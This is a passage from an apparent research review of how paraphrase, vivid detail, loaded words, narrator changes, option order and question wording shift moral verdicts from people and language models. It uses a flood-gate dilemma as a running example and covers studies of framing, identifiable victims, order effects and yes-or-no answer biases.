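The three studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example because two of the studies tested it. It was among the reasoning models that were insensitive to wording when choosing between gambles, but it changed 32.6% of its recommendations with the wording when Zhang and colleagues asked it for advice. The gambles usually have a better option that a model can find by arithmetic. The advice scenarios give a probability but don't fully describe the stakes, so the model has to use judgment, and it can answer "uncertain".

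Reasoning settings probably matter too. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off the reasoning step of Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked every model for a single letter. They left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But that finding concerned real gains and losses, so it doesn't show how a reasoning model would respond to two descriptions of the same deaths. The result for GPT-5, a reasoning model, suggests that gain-loss wording can still affect models that reason.

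The main figures also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues report the share of matched prompts that got different answers, with the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) set to zero. Chandramouli and Gernand report the difference between two percentages, based on repeated answers at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, a model that only slightly prefers the gamble will choose it nearly every time, so a small change in that preference can either reverse the answer or have no effect. At a temperature of 1, the same change would usually shift the percentages a little.

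Some differences between models remain even when the task is the same. GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive of the seven models that gave advice. With four information cards, its gap was still 66 points, while GPT-4.1's had fallen to 4. A tester therefore can't assume that one model's gain-loss sensitivity applies to another, even one from the same company.

Researchers could test the effect of reasoning directly by giving one model Mara's choice between the two gates with its reasoning step on and then off. The gates have the same expected number of survivors, so a model can't choose between them by calculating. Half of the prompts would mention only who lives and half only who drowns, with "exactly" before each number in the sure option, and all would end with "Which gate should Mara open?" If the wording changed the model's choices only when reasoning was off, that would be good evidence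 that reasoning prevents this effect. If the wording still changed its choices with reasoning on, the apparent immunity of reasoning models would probably be limited to problems they can solve by calculation.

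## Vivid detail, loaded words and the narrator's point of view

A paraphrase can report the same deaths and the same survivors and still tell the story differently. Four such edits to Mara's case might look like this:

| Edit | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vivid detail | "One person in the side tunnel will drown." | "One person in the side tunnel will drown, screaming for help in the dark." |
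| Making the question abstract | "Should Mara open the gate?" | "May anyone ever kill one person to save five?" |
| Choosing a loaded word | "One person drowned." | "Mara's victim drowned." |
| Changing the narrator | "Mara opened the gate." | "I opened the gate." |

A single rewrite can easily combine several of these changes. If a tester asks a language model for a livelier version of the flood story, the model may name the man, describe his fear and make Mara the narrator.

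### Vivid detail and named victims

Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene proposed in 2012 that mental pictures make people less willing to sacrifice one person for several. In their experiments, people who thought more visually disapproved of such sacrifices more often, and people disapproved less often while also doing a visual task. Participants also tended to picture the person who would die more than the people who would live. This suggests that a vivid rewrite could shift verdicts, but the experiments tested how people process a dilemma, not the effect of vivid wording.

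The direction of the shift probably depends on whose suffering the writer describes. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier research in which vivid descriptions of direct harm made people adhere more to moral rules, while vivid descriptions of the suffering an act would relieve made them more willing to break one. Describing screams from the side tunnel should therefore make readers less likely to approve of opening Mara's gate, and describing screams from the main tunnel should make them more likely to approve.

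Some vivid details also add facts. Saying that a man will take ten minutes to drown, or that he is already dying of an injury, changes the case because readers couldn't have guessed it. Mentioning his terror is a cue-changing edit, since readers can guess that a drowning man is terrified.

A story also becomes more vivid when "one person" is given a name and a history. Psychologists long believed that people care much more about an identified individual than about anonymous or statistical victims, which they call the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, found that people gave more than twice as much in response to an appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as to one that described millions of victims with statistics. People who were told about this discrepancy gave less to the girl but no more to the statistical victims.

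Later studies cast doubt on the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the test from *Sympathy and callousness* and found that identification explained essentially none of the variation in people's responses (at most 0.3%, according to the 95% confidence interval). Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, closely replicated another classic experiment, from Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005). The replication's 2,003 American participants were no more willing to contribute for one identified victim than for one unidentified victim.

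Gilad Feldman summarizes the wider evidence in a signed peer review. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.1. When Maier and colleagues reanalyzed those results and adjusted for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002. Because Feldman worked on both replications, confirmation from another group would be welcome, but the meta-analysis did include a study of 12,802 people by other researchers, which found a correlation of 0.004.

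*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot bias triggers in news stories, defines the effect as a "far stronger emotional response" to a named victim than to statistics.

These experiments mostly concerned helping and donations, so they don't rule out that a name can affect a moral verdict, but they suggest that calling the man in the side tunnel "Tom" is a fairly safe edit. "Tom, a father of two" is different, because many people think it matters whether children depend on him. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already warned that identifying a victim usually provides information about them, and that people may respond to that information.

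### Added context in 22 models

Sauter and Schirmer tested how models respond to this sort of context, using 302 dilemmas from an existing collection, each of which sets a moral rule against some benefit. They had GPT-4o write up to three new versions of each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and one replaced a stranger with somebody close. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the two options, so that most effects of layout would cancel out.

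In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The table shows the edits to this story. It also shows how many percentage points more often people and two of the models chose to break the rule, averaged over all the dilemmas they judged with that kind of edit:

| Kind of edit | Change to the hostage story | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
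|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | adds "which could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" | 8.3 | 5.3 | 17.5 |
| Emotion | adds "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording" | 10.5 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| Relationship | "a group of hostages" becomes "your family" | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The relationship edit clearly changes the case, since most people think they owe more to their family than to strangers. So does the benefits edit. The original story does not mention further crimes, so killing the leader now has an added benefit. The emotional edit is closest to a mere cue, because readers would expect hostages to be frightened, but it also reveals that a recording exists and that the hostages are pleading for help.

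Sauter and Schirmer chose these features because they consider them morally relevant, so they don't call the shifts inconsistent. They leave open how sensitive a model should be, and suggest that a legal assistant might need to respond less to such context than a personal assistant.

The ranking in the human survey, with relationships first and benefits last, is uncertain. Participants judged only 20 of the dilemmas, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (4 to 13 points for benefits, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for relationships). Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favored the emotional and relational edits.

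The averages hide large differences between topics. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, adding a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the choice of some GPT-4 and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, descriptions of agony swayed people but had little effect on most models. Testers therefore can't assume that a model unaffected by emotional language in one dilemma will be unaffected in another.

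Turning on the reasoning step changed GPT-5.1's average shifts by less than 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, it reduced the shift caused by mentioning benefits from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

The experiment had no control condition with irrelevant additions, so part of each shift could have come from the extra text itself. That probably isn't the main explanation, because when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added or changed trivial details, the resulting flips went about equally in both directions, while Sauter and Schirmer's edits pushed nearly all the models toward breaking the rule.

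### From a case to a principle

Replacing a particular case with an abstract description can affect moral judgments much more than adding detail does. The philosopher Scott Kimbrough describes an experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe on moral responsibility in an imaginary Universe A, where earlier events completely determine everything that happens, including people's decisions.

One group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and kills his wife and children to be with his secretary. Asked whether Bill is fully morally responsible, 72% said yes. The other group answered a general question, whether it is possible for a person in Universe A to be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no.

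These answers conflict. Bill is a person in Universe A, so if he is responsible, it is possible for somebody there to be responsible. At most 14% of the second group accepted that possibility. If the two groups were alike, at least 58% of people (72 minus 14) would have contradicted themselves by giving both answers.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion was the cause. In another experiment, they compared two wrongdoers in a universe like Bill's. About 64% of participants said that a rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a man who cheats on his taxes. Both descriptions were about individuals, so concreteness alone can't explain the difference. But rape is a far worse crime, so the comparison doesn't isolate emotion.

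An abstract question is not a paraphrase of a concrete one, even when the two are logically connected. If a model says that Mara may open the gate and that doing so kills somebody, it should also say that people may sometimes kill one person to save five. But a model that says Mara may not open the gate can consistently say that killing one to save five is permissible in some other case. A tester can use such a pair to catch a model that permits the killing in Mara's case and also says it is never permissible, but shouldn't require the two answers to match.

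Smaller steps toward abstraction can be harmless, such as changing "Mara, the engineer" to "an engineer", which removes only a name. But rewriting the story as "a person can redirect a threat from five people to one" changes the case, because it removes the flood, the gate and Mara's job, any of which a reader might consider relevant.

### Euphemisms and the label "victim"

A writer can also keep the case concrete and replace a single word. In 2021, Alexander Walker and colleagues found that people judged actions more favorably when a euphemism replaced a harsher term, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture". The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants also read a detailed description of the action. This suggests that the effect arises partly because the euphemism leaves people unsure what happened.

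The same problem can arise in Mara's story. "One person passed away" suggests a natural death, so substituting it for "one person drowned" changes the case. If the text has already described the drowning, "passed away" only softens the tone, which makes it a cue-changing edit. "Murder" is riskier than "kill" because it usually means a wrongful killing, so writing that Mara murdered the man already answers the moral question.

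Calling somebody a victim can have a similar effect. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, tested this in five experiments with 2,941 Americans. Participants read an invented news report that presented one party, the other party or neither as the victim. They then rated their support for each person from 0 to 6, based on questions such as how much empathy they felt and how responsible the person was.

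In the first experiment's report, a student named Emma accuses another student, David, of sexual assault. Average support for David was 2.35 without any victim language, 2.77 when the report presented him as a victim of false allegations and 2.18 when it presented Emma as a victim of assault. Whether the students described themselves as victims or a friend did so made no detectable difference.

The effect was larger in a report about domestic violence, where changing who was the supposed victim shifted support by about half a standard deviation. It also appeared in a report where nobody disputed the act, a police officer's shooting of an unarmed man. Each man received about a third of a standard deviation more support when he was the supposed victim than when the other man was.

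After giving their ratings, participants copied the part of the report that had influenced them most. Depending on the experiment, 30% to 44% of those who had read a victim version cited the victim language, and the effect was concentrated in this group. The researchers conclude that some people treat the label as useful information while others disregard it. That may be right, but people who already sympathized with David could also have cited the label to justify their view.

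The reports also differed in more than a label. The version that favored Emma added that friends had "rallied around" her and that she deserved to be believed. In the police report, a witness who had seen everything sided with one party. A reader could reasonably treat these details as evidence, so the results don't show how much effect the word "victim" has by itself.

The second experiment also compared a short account of an alleged assault with a much more detailed one, and the extra detail had no clear effect on support. This is only weak evidence that detail doesn't matter, because the longer account included both the alleged violence and the accused woman's reasons for doubting the complaint.

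Language models seem to favor victims too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's moral character higher when that person had suffered a minor harm. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, close to the human result, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the harm was part of the story, so the models may have responded to the harm itself rather than to a label.

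In the flood story, neither "a victim of the flood" nor "Mara's victim" belongs in an ordinary paraphrase set. The first is a cue-changing edit that mainly adds sympathy. The second also implies that Mara wronged him, which is what the model has to judge.

### When the narrator changes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that viewpoint edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts looks like strong evidence that models care who tells a story. But the edits changed several other things as well.

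The posts came from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. Four models, all now well behind the best ones available, had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there isn't enough information. These were the flip rates:

| Edit | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
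| Persuasive cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint edits | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |

The original posts already had first-person narrators. One of the two viewpoint edits kept the narrator, removed references to Reddit and ended the post with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The other edit turned the narrator into "the main person" and flipped 27.3%. The headline figure is the average of these two rates.

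Differences in the question and answer labels probably caused some of the flips. For an original post, the model had to decide whether the writer was "the asshole" and answer with the forum's own abbreviations. For a rewritten post, the labels referred to who was "at fault". These are different questions because someone can be at fault for a careless mistake without being an asshole.

The third-person rewrites were also more formal than the originals and sometimes removed information. In one post, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair", which omits the fact that the partner was a man.

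The published flip rates can't isolate the effect of the narrator. If one rewrite differs from the original in 21.3% of verdicts and the other in 27.3%, the two rewrites could differ from each other in anywhere from 6% to 48.6% of verdicts. Comparing the two rewrites directly, with the same question and labels, would give a much better estimate.

Changing only the narrator may still change the case, because a first-person account is testimony from somebody with an interest in the verdict. If Mara says "I had no time to warn him", a careful reader may wonder whether that is true, but most readers will accept the same claim from an anonymous narrator as a fact of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can also subtly change how responsible or how socially close a person seems.

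A tester could separate the narrator from the source of the information with three versions:

- "I had no time to warn the man before I opened the gate."
- "According to Mara, she had no time to warn the man before she opened the gate."
- "Mara had no time to warn the man before she opened the gate."

In the versions with "I" and "According to Mara", the reader has only Mara's word, so a difference between the model's judgments of the two would probably come from the change of narrator. A difference between "According to Mara" and the plain third-person version would suggest that the model gives less weight to her account, although "according to" can itself hint at doubt.

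Replacing "Mara" with "I" is therefore a case-changing edit if the verdict depends on something readers have only her word for, but a cue-changing edit if every version establishes the facts independently of her account. Replacing "Mara" with "you" is best treated as case-changing because, as Demaree-Cotton pointed out, readers know more about themselves than about a character.

### What narrators say about themselves

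Narrators also try to influence the verdict, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested six cues of this kind. Adding that other people blamed the narrator ("Most people I talked to say I overreacted") had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Insisting on having done nothing wrong backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. The original ended with him asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him.

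van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two posts factually identical, but the man's doubt could be relevant. Someone who asks whether he went too far seems more willing to respect his girlfriend's choice than someone who is sure he didn't. Another self-justifying rewrite deleted the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up", which removes evidence of remorse. These edits can change the case even though nobody in the story acts differently.

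The same goes for some of the surface edits. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details may well matter. In the sample of 100 rewrites, one checker found unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

Adding "This isn't the first time she has flooded a tunnel" to Mara's story changes the case. It is harder to tell whether adding "Everyone she talked to says she did the right thing" does. Other people's approval doesn't make an act right, but it is evidence if they know more than the reader does. A tester should leave out statements of approval unless the aim is to measure social pressure.

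### The instructions around the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed the protocol, meaning the instructions that tell a model how to judge. Normally, the model gave its verdict first and then explained it. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. This average conceals a wide range, from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39% for GPT-4.1, which had been the most consistent of the four when it judged an identical prompt repeatedly.

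Sending only the post, without instructions, changed 55% of verdicts. The models now answered in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the five categories. This sorting was unreliable, so some of the apparent changes in verdict must be sorting errors. In a check of 59 replies, the sorting model agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two humans agreed with each other 67.8% of the time.

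A simpler result is more trustworthy, because the raters and the model agreed much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. With the usual instructions, 38.2% of verdicts put the narrator alone at fault. Without instructions, 9.2% did, and the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice. So a model that judges people harshly in a test may be much gentler with a user who just describes a quarrel.

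van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story. Their samples don't quite support that comparison. To study protocols, they selected posts so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were by far the most stable. The protocol sample therefore contained more borderline cases, which would raise its flip rates under any kind of change.

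Reasoning did little to make the models more consistent across protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and R1, its reasoning counterpart, in 61.3%.

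## The order of options and the wording of the question

A tester can change the model's verdict on Mara's story without changing any of the facts in it. The tester might show the model another dilemma first, list the possible answers in a different order, or have it answer "B" instead of "no". The tester might also ask whether opening the gate is "permissible" rather than "right", or whether the model opposes opening it rather than whether it approves. Some of these changes alter what the question means, so they don't belong in a paraphrase set. Others keep the meaning the same, and the tester can cancel their effects by using both versions equally often, which is called counterbalancing.

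### How one dilemma affects the next

When people judge several dilemmas in a row, an earlier one can change their verdict on a later one. Petrinovich and O'Neill tested this in the second part of their research by asking participants to rate, from −5 to +5, how far they agreed with the action in each of three or five dilemmas. One group started with the action that the researchers expected people to accept most readily, and another read the same dilemmas in reverse order.

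One series of dilemmas began with diverting a trolley from five people toward one. The second action was scanning a healthy person's brain, which would kill him but save five others, and the third was cutting up a healthy person for his organs. The average rating for diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the other two actions hardly changed.

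Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that order mattered in a series made up only of trolley problems and had no major effect in two more varied series, including this one. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found that order affected at least one dilemma in all three. The original analysis looked for a change in the pattern across a whole series, while the reanalysis compared dilemmas one at a time. Making more comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance, but other researchers have found the same shift. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people called diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, but only 78% did after judging whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. About half accepted pushing him in either order.

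Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that in such results, order seemed to affect only actions that people normally accept, and only right after an action that they reject. They suggest that people carry a condemnation over to the next case if the two seem similar enough. To test this, they put three intermediate cases between the footbridge and the switch, each only slightly different from the one before. According to Demaree-Cotton, when the switch case came first, 32% of participants said that the agent shouldn't divert the trolley, compared with 68% when the series started with the footbridge. Only 25 people read each order, so these figures are rough.

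Philosophers might be expected to resist such effects, since they have usually thought about these cases before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two cases about a runaway boxcar in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad):

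| Action that kills one and saves five | Average when judged first | Average when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the boxcar with a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a person onto the track with a lever | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a person onto the track | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The switch case moved from the good side of the scale to the bad side, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations. The smaller shifts in the other two cases suggest that Wiegmann and colleagues' pattern is a tendency rather than a strict rule. With 25 people per group, they could easily have missed shifts this small.

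Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. So did philosophers who said they were experts on trolley problems or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. This was a larger change than among the other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

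Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long, but their order effects were no smaller.

An order effect can come from reflection. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man may conclude that diverting the boxcar is wrong for the same reason. But the order in which a person reads the two cases doesn't change whether they are alike in the ways that matter.

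### What a fresh session removes

A model that reads Mara's case in a fresh session has no earlier verdict to carry over, so the order of cases can't affect it. Order can affect the model if the tester puts ten dilemmas into one prompt to save money, or starts the prompt with worked examples from other dilemmas.

Wiegmann and colleagues distinguish the order of cases from the order of information within a case, such as whether a text describes an action's bad consequences before its good ones. A prompt about Mara has to mention either the main tunnel or the side tunnel first, and if it lists the possible answers, one of those must also come first. Starting a new session does not change the order within a prompt, so the tester has to keep that order fixed or counterbalance it.

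Human participants often judge a series of dilemmas, so their later answers may reflect the earlier ones. If a model judges each dilemma in a fresh session, it is fairer to compare its answers with the first answer each person gave.

### Different moral terms ask different questions

A language model that paraphrases "Should Mara open the gate?" could easily produce "Would it be acceptable for Mara to open the gate?", which sounds similar but has a different meaning. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* makes this point about well-known experiments that asked whether an act was "appropriate". An act can be forbidden, required, or permissible but not required, and "appropriate" doesn't make clear which of these the participant has to judge.

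Three people with different views of Mara's choice would answer as follows:

| View of opening the gate | "Is it permissible?" | "Is it required?" | "Is it wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must open it | yes | yes | no |
| She may open it or leave it shut | yes | no | no |
| She must not open it | no | no | yes |

Someone who holds the middle view, that an act is acceptable but not obligatory, can say yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction. Many people seem to hold this view about the trolley. In the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, when the switch case came first, 94% called diverting the trolley acceptable but only 34% called it obligatory. The word "right" can have either meaning, since "It's all right to open it" means that Mara may, while "It's the right thing to do" suggests that she should.

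Does the choice of term matter much in practice? O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 Americans 15 short stories about questionable behavior. Each person rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. The adjective was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and each person saw the same one throughout. These were the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning stronger disapproval:

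| Stories | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Victimless acts, such as incest between adults | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Disgusting eating habits | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

Adding "morally" before the adjective lowered disapproval of disgusting eating from 4.09 to 3.37, perhaps because people see it as bad manners rather than a moral failing. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording for lying, moral luck, or stories that contrasted harm with offense. They conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different terms. No effect moved an average across the midpoint of the scale, so people did not, for example, approve of incest under one adjective and condemn it under another.

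That is more reassuring for a researcher who compares averages than for a tester who counts changed verdicts, because many individuals can cross the midpoint while the average stays on one side of it. In the trolley cases, the order of the stories mattered more than the adjective, which had no clear overall effect. Average disapproval was 3.73 when people started with the switch and 4.90 when they started with the footbridge.

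Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, argue that the terms used to ask for moral judgments are not interchangeable. They had 660 people judge dilemmas in which a fairly small wrong would prevent a greater harm, and each person answered with every term. The abstract mentions seven terms, but the method description lists six: whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. People judged the act more harshly in response to "should" or "best action" than to any other term.

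Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two terms emphasize the calculation of costs and benefits, so people answer harshly to avoid seeming cold. There is a simpler explanation in the table of views about Mara. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but optional will deny that it is wrong and deny that the agent should do it. The second answer looks harsher on a scale of condemnation, though the person's opinion hasn't changed.

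The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. O'Hara and colleagues compared four ways of condemning an act, and the later study found its clearest differences with two terms that weren't among those four. The designs also differ. A person who sees only "wrong" can't compare it with "blameworthy", while a person who answers six similar questions in a row may assume that the researcher wants six different answers. The remaining dispute is partly about interpretation, because Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal argue that a small effect can still be theoretically important. Their own evidence is mixed, because adding the term to their statistical model didn't improve it when they grouped the ratings by dilemma instead of by participant.

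They also varied whether the act was legal. On a seven-point scale, average condemnation was about 3.4 when the act was legal, 3.9 when the text didn't mention the law and 4.4 when the act carried a four-year prison sentence. The law affected ratings of "impermissible" almost twice as strongly as it affected the other ratings. Some readers may thus take "Is it permissible for Mara to open the gate?" to be partly about the rules of her job. This could also explain a result that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite from a 2015 study by Gold, Pulford and Colman, in which more people said that the agent should divert the trolley than said that diverting it was permissible. The result is strange because, in the philosophical sense of the words, anything a person morally ought to do is also permissible.

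### Judging an act and choosing it

"Would you open the gate?" is a question about behavior rather than morality, since people can admit that they would do something wrong. Liu and Liao (2019), in *Virtue and Moral Conduct*, asked 578 students both kinds of question about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' average rating was 3.35 for whether the killing was morally acceptable and 3.96 for whether they would do it.

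Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes two opposing effects of wording that may explain why. Moral rules influence people's answers more when the question is whether an act is acceptable, while a general preference for doing nothing influences them more when the question is what they would do. Both are reasons to refuse a killing, so asking "Would you?" may increase refusals in some dilemmas and reduce them in others.

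Answers to the two questions can also depend on different facts. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of 240 people, a close relationship with the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. Asking a language model what "you" would do adds another problem, because "you" could mean Mara, an ordinary person in her place or the AI system itself.

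People can give opposite answers to the same moral comparison when the task changes. *Moral preference reversals* also tested this, again comparing a direct killing that saves many with an indirect one that saves a few. Some participants rated the acts or chose between them, while others did a matching task, in which people typically fill in a number that would make two options equally good. The direct killing came out as the better act more often in matching than in rating or choosing.

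Ratings and choices can also conflict. In the same paper's earlier experiments, people's ranking of the two killings reversed when they saw both together. This suggests that the conflict can arise because a person can rate each act separately but has to compare the acts to choose between them. A tester who gets separate ratings of opening the gate and leaving it shut, and then asks which is better, might therefore get a reversal without changing the story. Ratings and choices should not count as two answers to the same paraphrase.

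### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve of opening the gate? Answer only with yes or no." may favor opening the gate, but it may also tend to say "yes" or to pick whichever answer comes first. The yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues reported shows that such tendencies can be strong. Also asking "Do you oppose opening the gate?" can reveal that something other than the model's opinion is affecting its answers, but not what.

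Huang separated the possible causes with a crossed design, which tests every combination of several features. The study used 20 dilemmas, almost all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each, one option breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 1.35 million prompts, each in a fresh session. Most models ran with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

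The simplest crossing combines two features. One is polarity, meaning whether the question asks if the model approves or opposes. The other is whether the prompt offers "yes or no" or "no or yes". Here is how it could work for Mara, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the share of answers in favor of opening the gate, so it counts "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose":

| Question (invented data) | "yes or no" | "no or yes" |
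|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve of opening the gate?" | 60% | 40% |
| "Do you oppose opening the gate?" | 60% | 80% |

A tester who flipped the question but always wrote "yes or no" would find 60% support both times and conclude that the model was perfectly consistent. With "no or yes", support differs by 40 points. To find the causes, first subtract the "oppose" figure from the "approve" figure in each column:

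- "yes or no": 60 − 60 = 0
- "no or yes": 40 − 80 = −40

When "yes" comes first, this difference is the pull of the word "yes" plus the pull of the first position. When "no" comes first, it is the pull of the word minus the pull of the position. Half the sum of the differences therefore gives the effect of the word, and half of what remains after subtracting one from the other gives the effect of position:

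- word: (0 + (−40)) / 2 = −20
- position: (0 − (−40)) / 2 = +20

This imaginary model's support for an option falls 20 points when the option is labeled "yes" and rises 20 points when the option's label comes first. In the left-hand column, the two biases cancel out. The average of all four cells, 60%, is the best estimate of the model's support for opening the gate.

A model that favors "yes" may favor the word itself or the affirmative answer it expresses. To separate the two, Huang added versions with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Varying the polarity of the question ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the answers and the meaning of the letters gives eight versions. If a model still tends to give the affirmative answer to both questions, whatever its letter or position, neither the letter nor the position can be the cause. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

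These are the results for three models with reasoning switched off, where 1 would be the strongest possible pull. Negative numbers mean a pull toward "no" or toward the answer that comes last:

| Model | Total gap with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
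| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong bias toward the word "no" and toward the last answer, but almost no bias between affirmative and negative answers when they were labeled with letters. The exact figures are uncertain because the model gave usable answers for only 43% of the planned sets of four matching yes-or-no prompts.

GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, yet it had the largest verdict attachment of any configuration. Perhaps it favors affirmative answers but avoids the word "yes", so the two tendencies cancel out when "yes" is the affirmative answer. Or perhaps assigning meanings to letters creates a preference that the ordinary question doesn't. The attachment persisted when other symbols replaced the letters. But when Huang reworded the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the attachment shrank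 from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. It therefore depends heavily on those two verbs, and it is too early to call it a general feature of the model's moral judgment.

"Approve" and "oppose" aren't exact opposites, so someone who is neutral about the gate can truthfully answer no to both questions. Huang's results are evidence against neutrality being the main reason Sonnet 4.5 answered no to both. If it were, the model should also have given two negative answers when the letters stood for yes and no, but its bias almost disappeared.

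### Why easy dilemmas hide the bias

Huang also measured the models' opinions without yes-or-no questions, by having them rate how acceptable each option was on scales such as 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Subtracting one option's average rating from the other's gives a number θ between −1 and 1, which is zero when a model rates both equally acceptable. The ratings varied with the wording, but much less than the yes-or-no answers did.

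Comparing the two kinds of answer showed that the biases had most effect when θ was close to zero. Huang describes this with the formula

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where p is the chance that the model supports the option and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The number m is how far a feature such as the answer word shifts the model, in one direction for one version and the other direction for its opposite. The number s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting an option to supporting it.

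As another invented example, let m be 0.2 and s be 0.1. If θ is 0, the chance of support is 88% in one version and 12% in the other. If θ is 0.8, it is above 99% in both. The model is equally susceptible in the two dilemmas, but its responses differ clearly between versions only in the evenly balanced one.

A low flip rate can therefore have different causes. For GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off, 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were nearly balanced, and the answer word still had almost no effect, which is good evidence of consistency. For Gemini 3 Flash, only three were nearly balanced. Its average biases were close to zero, but the formula suggests that it was susceptible to both word and position. Testing a model only on dilemmas where it strongly favors one option will reveal little about how answer words and positions affect it.

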